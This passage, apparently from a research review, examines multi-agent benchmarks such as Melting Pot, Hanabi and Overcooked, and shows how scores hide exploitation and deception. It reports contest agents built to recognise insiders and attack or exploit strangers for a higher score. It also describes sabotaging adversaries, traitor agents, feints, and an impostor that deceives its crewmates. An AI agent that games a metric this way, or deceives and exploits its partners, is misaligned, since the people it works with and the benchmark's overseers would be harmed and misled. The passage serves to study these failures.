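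Only the Prediction Game experiment changed the agents' partners. Taking away observations or memory shows what agents need to succeed with familiar teammates, but not whether they can work with anyone else.

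## What did Melting Pot show about agents whose interests differ?

Melting Pot tests agents with strangers, whereas most of the StarCraft experiments tested them with the teammates they had trained with. In most Melting Pot worlds, each player collects its own reward, so an agent can earn more by cooperating with the strangers or by taking advantage of them. Either one raises the suite's main score. In a 2023 contest based on Melting Pot, several teams designed their entries to treat strangers differently from their own agents.

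### A score that leaves out the strangers

As the first section explained, focal agents train in a substrate and then meet unfamiliar background agents, either as the majority (resident mode) or as the minority (visitor mode). Leibo and colleagues compare this to the position of a self-driving car company, which can't know whether its cars will be rare or make up most of the traffic. Behaviour that works for a few can fail when everyone adopts it. In *Clean Up*, one player who never cleans the river does little damage, but if nobody cleans it, the group soon has no apples.

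The test draws each focal player independently from the trained population, so researchers can't enter a fixed team of two cleaners and five eaters. Every agent has to be ready to do either job.

To make a background agent, the designers first choose a behaviour, such as cleaning only when others are cleaning. They train a network to pursue several simple goals, and a short hand-written script switches between the goals in response to game events. The designers then watch each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes and reject it if it doesn't behave as intended.

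The main score is the focal population's average return per player:

R̄(f | M, c, g) = (1/m) Σᵢ cᵢ E[Rᵢ(π | M)].

Here M is the substrate, f is the focal population, g is the background population, and m is the number of focal players. Rᵢ is player i's return when everyone follows the joint policy π. The factor cᵢ is 1 for focal players and 0 for background players, so background players' returns don't affect the score.

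The Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section shows what can go wrong. Suppose there are two focal players and one background player, each pair plays one round, and the background player always cooperates. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, while defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 4 and the cooperator 0.

| | Each focal player | Background player | Total for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
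| **Everyone cooperates** | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 18 |
| **Focal players cooperate with each other and defect against the stranger** | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 14 |

The score rises from 6 to 7, but the stranger loses everything and the group as a whole is worse off. The focal players only need a way to recognise each other to do this.

Leibo and colleagues treated the background players' returns, and how equally those returns are spread, as secondary measures. Agapiou and colleagues didn't use the total return of all players as the main score because in purely competitive worlds one player's gain is another's loss, so the total is always zero and can't be used to rank players.

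### Agents trained for the common good

In the first experiments on the suite, Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning methods, A3C, V-MPO and OPRE, using one training run per method in each of the 21 substrates. They also trained a "prosocial" version of each method, in which players shared their rewards, so each agent learned to raise the group's average return instead of its own.

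Overall, the prosocial agents scored lower with strangers than the selfish ones did. In *Stag Hunt*, where cooperating pays well only if the other player cooperates too, prosocial A3C and OPRE agents did about as well in training as their selfish versions. In the test scenarios, the prosocial agents scored much closer to an agent that moved at random. The same happened in *Bach or Stravinsky*, where players want to coordinate but disagree about which option to choose. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that all of a prosocial agent's training partners had learned to cooperate, so it had no practice dealing with defectors, and they could exploit it.

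Sharing rewards also makes learning harder. If eight players split all their rewards, an agent's share doesn't clearly show whether its own action helped. The agent may also become a "lazy agent", which is rewarded for its teammates' work and never learns to contribute.

*Clean Up* was the main exception. Only prosocial agents learned to play it significantly better than random. Selfish agents didn't learn to do enough of the cleaning, which earned no reward.

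The main score also didn't capture an advantage of the prosocial agents. They scored worse than selfish agents, but in scenarios where focal players were not in the majority, background players usually earned more on average alongside them. The exceptions were the chemistry and cooking worlds, where prosocial agents hadn't learned the task and made poor partners. In *Chicken*, a game in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, prosocial agents greatly increased the background players' returns but made those returns slightly less equal, probably because not every background player found a prosocial agent to exploit.

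One training run per substrate is weak evidence. In 2022, Agapiou and colleagues repeated the comparison with three runs and more than twice as many substrates, and selfish agents again did better overall. But the list of exceptions grew to include *Prisoner's Dilemma*, two versions of *Commons Harvest*, and *Stag Hunt*, which had been one of the clearest failures the year before. Of the three methods, A3C, renamed ACB, went from last to first. They think the main reason was a component that rescales rewards during training. The results don't support a general rule that selfish training makes agents more robust. Both groups concluded that an agent would need to balance self-interest and concern for others depending on the situation.

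The scores are also hard to interpret because they are relative. Leibo and colleagues gave the worst agent in each scenario a 0 and the best a 1. Usually the worst was the random agent, and the best was an "exploiter", an agent trained directly on the test scenario. In *Coins*, the random agent did so badly that every trained agent appeared to do well, although none had learned to cooperate. In several other scenarios, the exploiter did no better than random play, which made the remaining scores look too high. In one set of cooking scenarios, the random agent did best because it stayed out of the way of the competent strangers.

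### The 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that tested these ideas on agents from outside the laboratory that created the suite. More than 600 people in over 100 teams competed for $10,000 in prizes. The organisers defined cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and partners. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Melting Pot Contest 2023*, agents would have to cooperate to get a high return in the contest's games.

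The contest used four substrates:

| Substrate | Players | Where interests conflict |
|---|---|---|
| *Clean Up* | 7 | Everyone needs a clean river, but only eating apples pays |
| *Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena* | 8 | Players collect "cooperate" or "defect" tokens, then meet and receive the matching payoffs |
| *Allelopathic Harvest* | 16 | Everyone benefits if one colour of berry takes over, but players prefer different colours |
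| *Territory: Rooms* | 9 | Players earn reward from walls they have painted, and can break into other rooms and eliminate their owners |

*Allelopathic Harvest* has 348 berry plants in three colours, with 116 of each at the start. At each step, an unripe berry ripens with probability 0.000005 × b, where b is the number of plants of its colour. That probability is 0.00058 at the start and would be 0.00174 if every plant were red, so berries would ripen three times as fast. But half of the players earn 2 for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other half prefer green. Each side therefore wants its own colour to take over, and every player would rather eat than spend time replanting.

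During development, teams could study 22 public scenarios, including the code for the background agents. Seventy-three teams submitted agents in this phase, and 23 reached the final with up to three entries each. The organisers ran those entries on 51 held-out scenarios, for 80 episodes per scenario. Teams never saw the background agents in these scenarios, but during a ten-day practice phase they had received scores on 12 of the 51 and could adjust their entries in response.

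AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, scaled the scores in each scenario so that the worst of Agapiou and colleagues' baseline agents got 0 and the best got 1. It averaged the results within each substrate, then across the four substrates. Eight of the 23 teams finished above 1. Their methods included learning from shaped rewards, cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, and mixtures of imitation and reinforcement learning, but the winner was a hand-written program.

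### Telling insiders from outsiders

The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate set of rules for each substrate. In *Territory: Rooms*, its agents began with a fixed sequence of turning around and firing the beam that paints walls, so any neighbour that didn't do the same had to be an outsider. When two players later came into view of each other, each was supposed to fire the beam once to show it was a member. From step 70, the agents broke through walls to take over unclaimed rooms and those of outsiders. If they could reach an outsider, they tried to get it within range of their weapon while staying out of its range.

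This works like a private convention in Hanabi, except that people wrote it deliberately and used it to decide whom to attack. It also got around the rule against fixed teams. In *Clean Up*, the winner's agents lined up along a wall, and at step 35 the two nearest to the water became cleaners while the rest ate apples. A cleaner could switch to eating if it saw enough other players in the water. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents preferred red tokens, which stand for defection.

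Other teams had similar ideas:

- Rookie planned for its agents in *Allelopathic Harvest* to turn themselves blue, an unpopular colour, so that they wouldn't attack each other. The team had mixed up the codes for red and blue and found out on the last day.
- Monkey_king's agents met beside the river in *Clean Up*, counted their teammates and divided up the work. If there were only two of them, one ate and the other cleaned only when apples ran short.
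- MeltingTeam thought the best policy in the Prisoner's Dilemma was to cooperate with its own agents and defect against everyone else. Its agents couldn't tell the two apart from images, so it trained them simply to cooperate.

Four of the five teams whose methods Trivedi and colleagues describe in detail built or wanted a way to favour their own agents. They arrived at this idea separately, which suggests that the scoring encouraged it.

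Teams whose focal agents earned high returns often left the background agents with low ones, and the problem was worst among the hand-written programs. In one recorded game of *Territory: Rooms*, two focal agents eliminated the only background agent and then divided the territory between themselves. In a *Clean Up* scenario, the background agents would clean the river if one focal agent started cleaning. The focal agents lined up to identify each other, got the background agents to begin cleaning, and then only ate.

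These recordings show that such behaviour happened, but not how often. Some scenarios in *Territory: Rooms* include aggressive strangers, and attacking them first may be reasonable self-defence. The lower returns of background players across many scenarios are better evidence of a general problem than any one recording.

The two highest-ranked teams did very well in a few substrates and very badly in others, and the winner had one of the weakest results in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Teams could rank high despite bad results because the ranking used average scores, and a score can go far above 1. A team with 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 in the four substrates would average 1.25 and beat a team that scored 1.1 in all of them. To check whether a few extreme episodes had decided the ranking, Trivedi and colleagues dropped the top and bottom quarters of the results. The order stayed the same, although the teams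 were much closer together.

### The organisers' three lessons

Trivedi and colleagues drew these lessons from the contest:

- Hand-written programs overfitted to the focal score more than learned agents did. The organisers had assumed that learned agents wouldn't exploit the difference between focal and background players, and they hadn't allowed for people programming agents to do so.
- Ranking teams on each substrate would have stopped them from winning through a few very high scores. The final scenarios may also have been too similar to the public ones.
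- Using several measures of social welfare would have discouraged antisocial behaviour.

The last of these seems the most important. More varied scenarios would make outsiders harder to recognise, but a team that still recognised them would gain by treating them badly. The original reason for not scoring everyone's total return didn't apply here, because the organisers had chosen scenarios in which agents could reach their goals while promoting social welfare. In the three-player example above, the total would have fallen from 18 to 14, which would have exposed the problem. In visitor mode, however, the total depends mostly on what the strangers do, so it would work better alongside the focal score than in place of it.

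The distinction between hand-written and learned agents is also less clear than the first lesson suggests. One team, Tess-v1, trained its *Territory: Rooms* agents with a reward of 1 for eliminating another player and 0.75 for capturing a wall. The agents learned their behaviour, but people had chosen to reward them for attacking.

### Which abilities did the scores reflect?

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the contest to find out whether the best entries were good at cooperating. All five authors had also worked on the contest report. They started from the organisers' 16 scenario labels, each marking whether success required something like reciprocity. They removed duplicates and kept only the labels associated with lower scores, reasoning that a real requirement should make a scenario harder. Seven remained: reciprocity, forgiveness, teaching, convention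 following, time pressure, being a visitor and dealing with prosocial newcomers.

For each entry, their model estimates an ability θⱼ between 0 and 1 for every label j, plus a "base chance" ρ that applies wherever a label is absent. The predicted score for a scenario is a product of seven factors:

Λ = λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ₇, where λⱼ = θⱼ if the scenario has label j, and λⱼ = ρ if it doesn't.

The factors are multiplied, so strength in one ability can't fully make up for weakness in another. The actual scores vary around Λ, and fitting the model means finding the abilities and base chance that best match them.

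The published estimates for the winner's best entry and for one of the entries from a lower-ranked team, Team 4, show how this works:

| | Winner | Team 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Base chance** | 0.837 | 0.806 |
| **Reciprocity** | 0.416 | 0.834 |
| **Predicted score with no labels** | 0.837⁷ ≈ 0.29 | 0.806⁷ ≈ 0.22 |
| **Predicted score with reciprocity only** | 0.837⁶ × 0.416 ≈ 0.14 | 0.806⁶ × 0.834 ≈ 0.23 |

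The base chances look almost equal, but multiplying them seven times gives the winner a clear lead in scenarios that require none of the seven abilities. When a scenario requires reciprocity, the model predicts that Team 4 will do better.

Tešić and colleagues found this pattern more widely. Higher-scoring entries had higher base chances, and some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity, following conventions or dealing with newcomers. Several learned entries, not only hand-written programs, had high base chances. Tešić and colleagues think leading teams may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation brought no extra benefit.

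### How much can the reanalysis establish?

A high base chance could also mean that an entry was more competent, for example at finding its way around the map, as Tešić and colleagues mention. The base chance is part of the prediction for any scenario that lacks even one of the seven labels, so it captures general skill as well as success where cooperation isn't needed. Keeping only the labels that went with lower scores also helped make entries look better where the labels were absent, though this doesn't explain the differences between entries.

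The winner only partly fits the pattern. Its estimated ability as a visitor was 0.974, above its base chance, so the model predicts higher scores for it when it is in the minority. Those scores may be a poor measure of cooperation, since a visitor to a group of altruists can do well by letting them work.

The labels are a weak point. Time pressure, partner choice and ostracism always appeared together in the same scenarios, and teaching always appeared with sanctioning (punishing others for what they do). The data can't separate the abilities within each group, so the "teaching" estimate might equally reflect sanctioning. Other labels appeared in only a few scenarios. The winner's estimate for forgiveness was 0.80, but the model's 94% range ran from 0.65 to 0.97. Entries did not differ significantly in forgiveness, teaching or coping with time pressure.

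For several entries, the model did poorly at predicting scores from the labels, and for two of the weakest it did no better than guessing each entry's average score. Tešić and colleagues interpreted only the entries for which the model explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores. They also left out the effect of the substrate, which is a serious gap because the winning team had written different rules for each substrate.

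Even the successful predictions were easier to make than they sound. Tešić and colleagues divided each entry's 80 episodes per scenario into 16 blocks, which gave 816 results. They used 653 to fit the model and 163 to test it. Since 653 isn't a multiple of 16, results from the same scenario must have ended up in both sets. The test therefore partly shows that the model can predict further episodes of scenarios it has already seen, and is weaker evidence of how well it would predict new scenarios.

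The analysis plausibly explains why agents could score highly without cooperating, but the background players' returns are more direct evidence that this happened.

### Melting Pot scores in 2025 and 2026

Trivedi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Melting Pot "remains an unsolved problem", with room to improve in most scenarios. Google DeepMind, which maintains the suite, had hoped that it would become a standard benchmark, but researchers have used it in quite different ways:

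- An experiment in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) used four substrates. Its authors chose the three where earlier agents' scores had varied least and the one where they had varied most.
- Zhang, Imani and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning*, tested a new training method on Melting Pot as well as in controlled experiments, and reported better stability and higher normalised returns.
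- *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) used one cooperative mining world, reduced to two players, with three of the official background agents. It notes that this prevents direct comparison with other benchmarks.

These results can't be combined into one measure of progress, and a normalised return in one paper may mean something quite different from a contest score.

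Some researchers have moved on to language models. *Hypothetical Minds* (2024) tested a language-model agent on the suite, and *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports on a successor contest. The most recent evidence from environments like Melting Pot's comes from *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026). It extended *Clean Up* and *Commons Harvest*, where apples grow back only while other apples remain nearby, and tested eight language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol.

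The models also had to discover hidden rules. In the new *Clean Up*, a player picks up two tools in order from four types, which gives 16 possible pairs. Seven pairs clean or lighten some kind of waste and the rest do nothing, so there are 16!/9! = 57,657,600 ways to assign the effects. Five copies of the same model played five trials with the same map and rules. They couldn't communicate, but each could keep notes from one trial to the next.

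Claude Opus 5.5 did best in both worlds. Learning the rules often raised returns but didn't reliably sustain cooperation. In *Clean Up*, fewer and fewer agents cleaned. In *Commons Harvest*, every team eventually used up the apples, even though the strongest model had written about the dilemma in its notes. Guo and colleagues also put five different models in one group. In *Clean Up*, one cooperative agent kept the river clean enough for everyone, but this lowered its own return. In *Commons Harvest*, no agent could keep the apples from running out.

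These are not Melting Pot scores, because the rules are different, there are no prepared background populations, and each model played only three configurations of each world. But as in the 2023 contest, ranking agents in the mixed group by their own return would give the one that kept the river clean no credit for what it did for the other four.

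## Why can a shared score not reveal deception or exploitation?

In the 2023 Melting Pot contest, agents took advantage of strangers, but the main score didn't measure this. Counting everyone's returns would have exposed the problem. That wouldn't work in Hanabi, Overcooked or SMAC, because teammates in those games always receive the same reward, so none of them can profit from another's loss.

### The equal-returns argument

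Suppose two agents receive the same reward at every step, whatever happens in the game. Their returns are then equal in every possible history, and so are their average returns. For every pair of policies π₁ and π₂,

J₁(π₁, π₂) = J₂(π₁, π₂),

where Jᵢ is agent i's expected return. To exploit its partner, agent 1 would need another policy, π₁′, that raises its own return and lowers the partner's:

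J₁(π₁′, π₂) > J₁(π₁, π₂) and J₂(π₁′, π₂) < J₂(π₁, π₂).

But J₁ and J₂ are always the same number, so one can't rise while the other falls. This also rules out deception, if deception means causing a false belief in order to gain at someone else's expense. An agent can still cause a false belief, but it can't gain at the other's expense. The argument holds regardless of how clever the agents are, what they can see or whether they can talk.

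Two small games show the difference. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes two drivers who meet on a narrow road. If both move left or both move right, they pass safely and get 1 each. Otherwise they collide and each get 0. *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025) studies a Prisoner's Dilemma in which players can first make a non-binding promise to cooperate. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 1 + r, while the cooperator gets −r.

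Suppose that the drivers can make announcements too, that r is 0.5, and that player 2 believes whatever player 1 announces and acts on it:

| | Two drivers | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 tells the truth** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Player 1 lies** | 0, 0 | 1.5, −0.5 |

A driver who lies ends up in the same collision as the driver who believed the lie. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, the liar gains 0.5 and the other player loses 1.5.

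The argument works only if the rewards are exactly equal. In Melting Pot's *Daycare*, a parent can eat any fruit, while a child likes only one kind and can't reach the trees. If the child eats nothing for 200 steps, it has a tantrum and leaves the game for 100 steps, during which the parent earns nothing. Agapiou and colleagues describe the two players' rewards as strongly coupled but not equal. A parent could therefore gain by giving the child just enough fruit to prevent tantrums and eating the rest itself.

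The argument also applies only to what the score measures. If a person makes every soup in Overcooked while the agent stands idle, both get 20 points per soup, though the person may reasonably feel exploited.

### Misleading a teammate for the team's benefit

Agents that share a score have no incentive to deceive each other, but they may still be able to. Skilled Hanabi players regularly mislead their teammates. In the finesse, described in the first section, a hint makes one player think an unplayable card is playable, and a teammate who foresees the mistake first plays the card that must come before it.

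The "bluff" goes further. H-Group's *Level 11*, part of the guide to the conventions that many Hanab.live players use, gives a three-player example in which all the 2s are already on the stacks.

1. Alice hints "red" to Cathy, which points out a red 4. Under the group's conventions, Cathy will assume that the card is playable and must be the red 3.
2. Bob can see that it is a 4. He thinks Alice is relying on him to play the red 3 before Cathy makes a mistake, so he plays his newest card without knowing what it is.
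3. The card is the blue 3, which is also playable. Alice could see it all along.
4. Cathy notices that Bob played a blue card in response to a red hint. She realises that Alice was bluffing, works out that her own card is the red 4 and keeps it for later.

With one token, Alice has got one card played and another identified. Bob believed something false, but he shares the point.

H-Group allows a false impression only if it ends on the very next turn. It calls this a "fib" and forbids anything longer as a "lie". Another example shows why. The red 1 and blue 1 are on the stacks, and Alice hints "red" to point out Donald's red 3, which implies that someone has the red 2. Bob has a card he knows is a 2, so he plays it as the red 2. It turns out to be the blue 2, which is also playable, so nothing seems wrong. Cathy then concludes that she must have the red 2 and plays her newest card. It is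 the only blue 5, so the team loses it and can no longer complete the blue stack.

To plan a bluff, a player has to predict what one teammate will wrongly believe and what another will conclude afterwards. According to H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet*, a bluff is legal only if it would work on a player who had never heard of bluffs. Deceiving someone for personal gain would take the same skill, so Hanabi could help agents learn how to mislead others. But a high score doesn't show that they have learned this, since self-play agents can average 24 points using arbitrary codes. It also doesn't show what they would do if they could gain by misleading a partner.

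### Opponents and traitors

The equal-returns argument applies only to agents that share a reward, so a team can still gain by deceiving its opponents. SMAC gives teams little chance to do this, because the enemy army follows one scripted order and forms no beliefs about the allies' plans.

Researchers can also put a partner with a different goal into a team. *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) took control of one Stalker in a trained SMAC team and taught it to minimise the team's reward, while the other units kept their original policies. With the two most damaging training methods, the team lost every battle. *CuDA2* (2024) instead adds one to three "traitors" to the allied side and gives them the negative of the team's reward. They can't attack their teammates but can bump into them and break up their formation.

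In both cases, the researchers replaced the shared-reward game with one in which the traitor benefits when the team does badly. These experiments measure how much damage a hostile teammate can do, but they can't show whether an agent would turn hostile on its own, because the researchers gave it that goal. The win rate also doesn't show why a team lost, since a team that loses every battle because of a traitor scores the same as one that never learned to fight.

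### Three reasons a failure stays invisible

- The payoffs may rule it out. An Overcooked agent that keeps dishes from its partner loses its own reward for the soup, so it has no incentive to learn this.
- The game may lack the actions or partners that would produce it. In Melting Pot's Prisoner's Dilemma, breaking a promise to cooperate would pay, but players have no language in which to make one.
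- It may happen without affecting the score. In the 2023 contest, agents that eliminated an outsider lost no points for it.

Each problem needs a different solution. Counting everyone's returns can't reveal broken promises if no one in the game makes promises. Adding a chat channel to Overcooked would let the cooks lie to each other, but they would still gain nothing from lying because they share a score.

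In some Melting Pot scenarios, exploitation is the intended solution. In *Externality Mushrooms*, a red mushroom gives 1 point to whoever eats it, while a green one gives 2 points divided equally among all five players, or 0.4 each. A player can't move for five steps after eating a green mushroom, but digests a red one instantly. One scenario puts one focal player with four background players that prefer green. Agapiou and colleagues write that a successful focal player would exploit these cooperators by eating red mushrooms whenever it could. It would keep the full point for each red mushroom and still get 0.4 for every green one the others ate.

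*Gift Refinements* is similar. Raw tokens triple in number when a player gives them away, and in some scenarios the background players keep giving even if they get nothing back. According to the notes for one of these scenarios, the focal players don't need to return the gifts. A high score in such a scenario is evidence that an agent can exploit generous partners. But Melting Pot counts it the same as a high score earned by cooperating, so an average over many scenarios doesn't show whether the agent exploited its partners or cooperated with them.

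### Why a search for bad partners finds sabotage

Researchers can look for an agent's weaknesses by training an adversary to make that agent, called the victim, score as low as possible. This works well in competitive games, where the adversary can lower the victim's score only by playing well. In a shared-reward game, the adversary can lower it just by not doing its own part of the task.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) explains the problem using a small team game like this one. The victim chooses the row, the adversary chooses the column, and both get the number in the cell.

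| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The adversary always chooses E, which gives both players −1 whatever the victim does, so the victim can't learn anything from the result.

The same thing happens when researchers try to create a varied set of training partners. One approach rewards agents for doing well with their own partner and badly with everyone else, to encourage different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* reports that such agents learn to recognise when they are playing with a stranger and deliberately ruin the game. The paper's own method, CoMeDi, is designed to prevent this by making it harder for agents to tell strangers from familiar partners.

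Lauffer and colleagues found that this wasn't enough. In Overcooked's *Cramped Room*, CoMeDi agents scored 220 with their own partners and 2 with others, whom they kept from serving anything by standing in front of the plate dispenser. From the scores alone, this sabotage looks like a severe clash of conventions. Lauffer and colleagues argue that hiding the partner's identity can't solve the problem in general. For example, an action might earn 0.9 instead of 1 with an agent's usual partner and −1 instead of 0 with a stranger. No agent seeking a high score would choose it, but one rewarded for doing badly with strangers would, even if it couldn't tell who its partner was.

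### Searching only among rational partners

Lauffer and colleagues' solution is to restrict the adversary to rational policies. They call a policy π rational if it is a best response to at least one policy π′ that a partner might follow:

π ∈ BR(π′) for some π′.

In the table above, C is the best response to A, and D is the best response to B. E is never the best response, so the adversary can't use it. If the victim always plays A, the adversary now chooses D and the team gets 0. This result is useful to the victim because it could have scored 1 by playing B. If the victim plays A with probability p, its expected score is p when the adversary chooses C and 1 − p when it chooses D. The victim can therefore guarantee at most 0.5, by playing A and B equally often.

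It is difficult to impose this restriction directly, so their method, Rational Policy Gradient (RPG), gives the adversary a training partner called a manipulator:

1. The adversary plays with the manipulator in a separate copy of the game and learns to get the highest reward it can.
2. The updated adversary plays with the victim.
3. The manipulator changes its own policy so that the adversary's next update will make the victim score lower.
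4. The process repeats, and the researchers discard the manipulator at the end.

The adversary only ever tries to earn reward. The manipulator causes harm indirectly, by choosing the kind of partner the adversary learns to work with. For the third step, the algorithm calculates how a small change in the manipulator's policy would alter what the adversary learns. The adversary also spends a small part of its training with the victim. Otherwise the manipulator could succeed just by leaving the adversary unprepared for the victim's behaviour, the sort of brittleness Gessler and colleagues found in Overcooked.

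In *Cramped Room*, the search found a weakness in a self-play agent that scored 240 with its usual partner. The agent relied on both cooks moving around each other clockwise. When the adversary went counterclockwise, each cook waited for the other to move, and the score fell to 4.6. Cross-play had not revealed this weakness, since Gessler and colleagues found almost no gap between self-play and cross-play scores in this kitchen.

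Lauffer and colleagues also used manipulators to train varied partners. These agents scored 240 in *Cramped Room* both with their own partners and with others, which suggests that agents there don't have to choose between incompatible conventions. The clockwise agent failed because it was inflexible.

In another experiment, two agents collected red or green coins and scored if their coins matched, but they couldn't see each other's position. An unrestricted adversary reduced every victim's score to 0 by collecting no coins, so the search couldn't distinguish robust agents from fragile ones. One version of RPG looked for partners that another agent could work with but the victim couldn't. It reduced a self-play agent's score from 0.98 to 0.16, while an agent trained with rational adversaries still scored 0.84. Another version, which only minimised the victim's score, left the self-play agent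 at 0.96, so a search that finds no weakness may have missed one.

The Hanabi results are less informative. Lauffer and colleagues used two-player versions with only three or four colours and ranks, and tested how well agents from different training runs played together (cross-play). Self-play agents whose training encouraged more random play did much better in cross-play, probably because they settled on similar strategies. This surprised the researchers, given earlier results in the full game, and they suggest that the smaller game or their agents' lack of memory left less room for specialised strategies. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the private codes that cause trouble in ordinary Hanabi.

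With its added manipulators, RPG also took about three times as long to train varied partners, and there is no proof that it always arrives at rational policies.

More importantly for deception, every rational partner in a shared-reward game plays in a way that would help the team succeed with some teammate. RPG can find a partner that the victim misunderstands, but its restriction to rational partners excludes any that try to make the team fail. In a mixed-motive game, a rational partner can deliberately harm the victim. Lauffer and colleagues include a version of Chicken in which two cautious players get 0 each and two bold players lose 10 each. If only one player is bold, that player gets 1 and the cautious player gets −1. The restricted and unrestricted adversaries both play boldly, forcing the victim to be cautious and accept −1. The restriction doesn't prevent this exploitation because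 exploiting the victim is a rational way to earn reward.

### Does Melting Pot test deception?

Google DeepMind lists deception among the social interactions that Melting Pot was designed to test. Leibo and colleagues label several of the original worlds, including *Running with Scissors*, *Prisoner's Dilemma* and *Chicken*, as ones where good play may involve deception, though they describe these labels as only a rough guide.

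*Running with Scissors* shows how agents could deceive each other without language. Two players collect rock, paper and scissors tokens, then one challenges the other. Each player's move is a mix of the three, depending on what it has collected. Players can't see each other's inventories, but they can sometimes watch an opponent pick up tokens and prepare a counter. Leibo and colleagues note that this makes feints possible.

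Suppose a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. A player lets its opponent see it pick up one rock, then collects four scissors out of sight. The opponent expects rock and collects only paper. The first player's mixture is one-fifth rock and four-fifths scissors, so its reward is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. If the opponent had seen the scissors and collected only rock, the first player would have earned 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.8. The false impression gains the first player 1.4 points, even though the decoy rock weakens its final move.

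The game therefore allows and rewards deception, but the score doesn't show whether it happened. A player might win because it feinted, guessed well or faced an inattentive opponent. To tell these apart, researchers would have to check whether the player behaves differently when its opponent is watching. Against unfamiliar opponents, the agents that Agapiou and colleagues tested in these worlds scored close to random play, so their results are poor evidence of any skill, including deception.

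Without language, agents also can't make false promises, deny what they have done or invent reports about others. They can mislead only through their movements and other visible actions.

### Hidden Agenda

The most direct test of deception in the Melting Pot suite is a social deduction game, in which some players have secret roles. *Hidden-Role Games* (2023) defines the general type as games in which a team works towards a goal while adversaries hidden among its members try to sabotage it. Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Agenda*, designed a version inspired by the video game *Among Us*, and Agapiou and colleagues later added that version to Melting Pot.

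Four crewmates have to collect 32 fuel cells and put them in a central deposit. The fifth player is an impostor who can freeze crewmates for the rest of the game. The impostor knows everyone's role, but the crewmates know only their own. A vote starts every 200 steps, or as soon as another crewmate sees the impostor freeze someone. Players then have 25 steps to vote, see how the others are voting and change their own votes. Anyone who gets at least half of the final votes is out.

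The crewmates win by delivering the fuel or voting out the impostor, and the impostor wins if only one crewmate remains active. Each winner gets 4 and each loser gets −4. Agents also get small rewards for handling fuel, and the impostor gains 1 for freezing a crewmate, who loses 1. These rewards give the impostor a strong reason to deceive the crewmates, who have little reason to deceive one another.

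In ten training runs with a standard learning method, the impostor always ended up winning mainly by freezing crewmates. Kopparapu and colleagues then gave the agents an extra task during training, which was to predict who the impostor was. They also supplied the players' roles and distances to the part of the algorithm that estimates future reward. The agents didn't receive this information when they played. The ten new runs had three different outcomes:

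| Usual way of winning | Runs |
|---|---|
| Impostor freezes the crewmates | 5 |
| Crewmates vote out the impostor | 3 |
| Crewmates deliver the fuel | 2 |

In runs where the crewmates usually won, they learned to identify the impostor earlier. By the end, their predictions were about equally accurate in all three groups, perhaps because the impostors had also improved. When crewmates won by delivering fuel, they tended to work in pairs, and each pair usually voted the same way. Some impostors learned to freeze only crewmates who were alone.

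In one recorded game, the impostor fired at the pink crewmate and missed. The others apparently couldn't tell which of the two had fired, and they voted out pink. The impostor later fired at the green crewmate and missed, and green voted against the impostor almost continuously. The impostor first voted against green, then switched to a blue crewmate who was mistakenly voting against someone already out of the game. Another crewmate eventually sided with green, and the impostor lost.

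The apparent deception comes from one game, which Kopparapu and colleagues interpreted afterwards. The first vote may have gone wrong only because the situation was confusing. Freezing isolated crewmates is clearer evidence of concealment, though an impostor could learn to do this because witnesses trigger votes, without any idea of what the witnesses believe. The agents also trained and played with the same four partners, and the same agent was always the impostor, so the crewmates may have learned to spot that agent's habits.

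The Melting Pot version does use strangers, but they aren't very demanding. In one of its three scenarios, focal crewmates face an impostor that isn't very careful about being seen. In another, a focal impostor joins background crewmates that aren't very good at voting or detecting impostors. Focal agents can therefore do well in these two scenarios without detecting or practicing careful deception.

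## Could these games show the breaking of a norm?

Hanabi, Overcooked and SMAC can't show a norm being broken, because all players share one score and no player can gain by breaking a rule in a way that hurts the group. Two Melting Pot worlds, *Clean Up* and *Allelopathic Harvest*, can show it, because they reward players for leaving the work to others and let the rest of the group punish them for it. In the main experiments on norms in worlds like these, however, researchers gave the agents the rule, a reward for punishing, or both.

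### Clashing conventions and broken norms

Lewis's definition of a convention requires that if all but one member of a group follow the convention, everyone, including the last member, prefers that the last member follow it too. Someone who drives on the left where everyone else drives on the right is in as much danger as the others. When two Hanabi agents interpret a red hint differently, neither gains from the confusion, and they could fix it just by learning each other's code for hints.

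When everyone else in a group follows a norm, the last member may still be better off breaking it. According to *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri holds that people follow a social norm on condition that others who matter to them follow it or approve of it. Punishment also affects whether they comply. *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* describes enforcement as a way to offset what an agent would gain from breaking a norm.

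The Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section shows how this works. Suppose the group takes 2 points from anyone who defects:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
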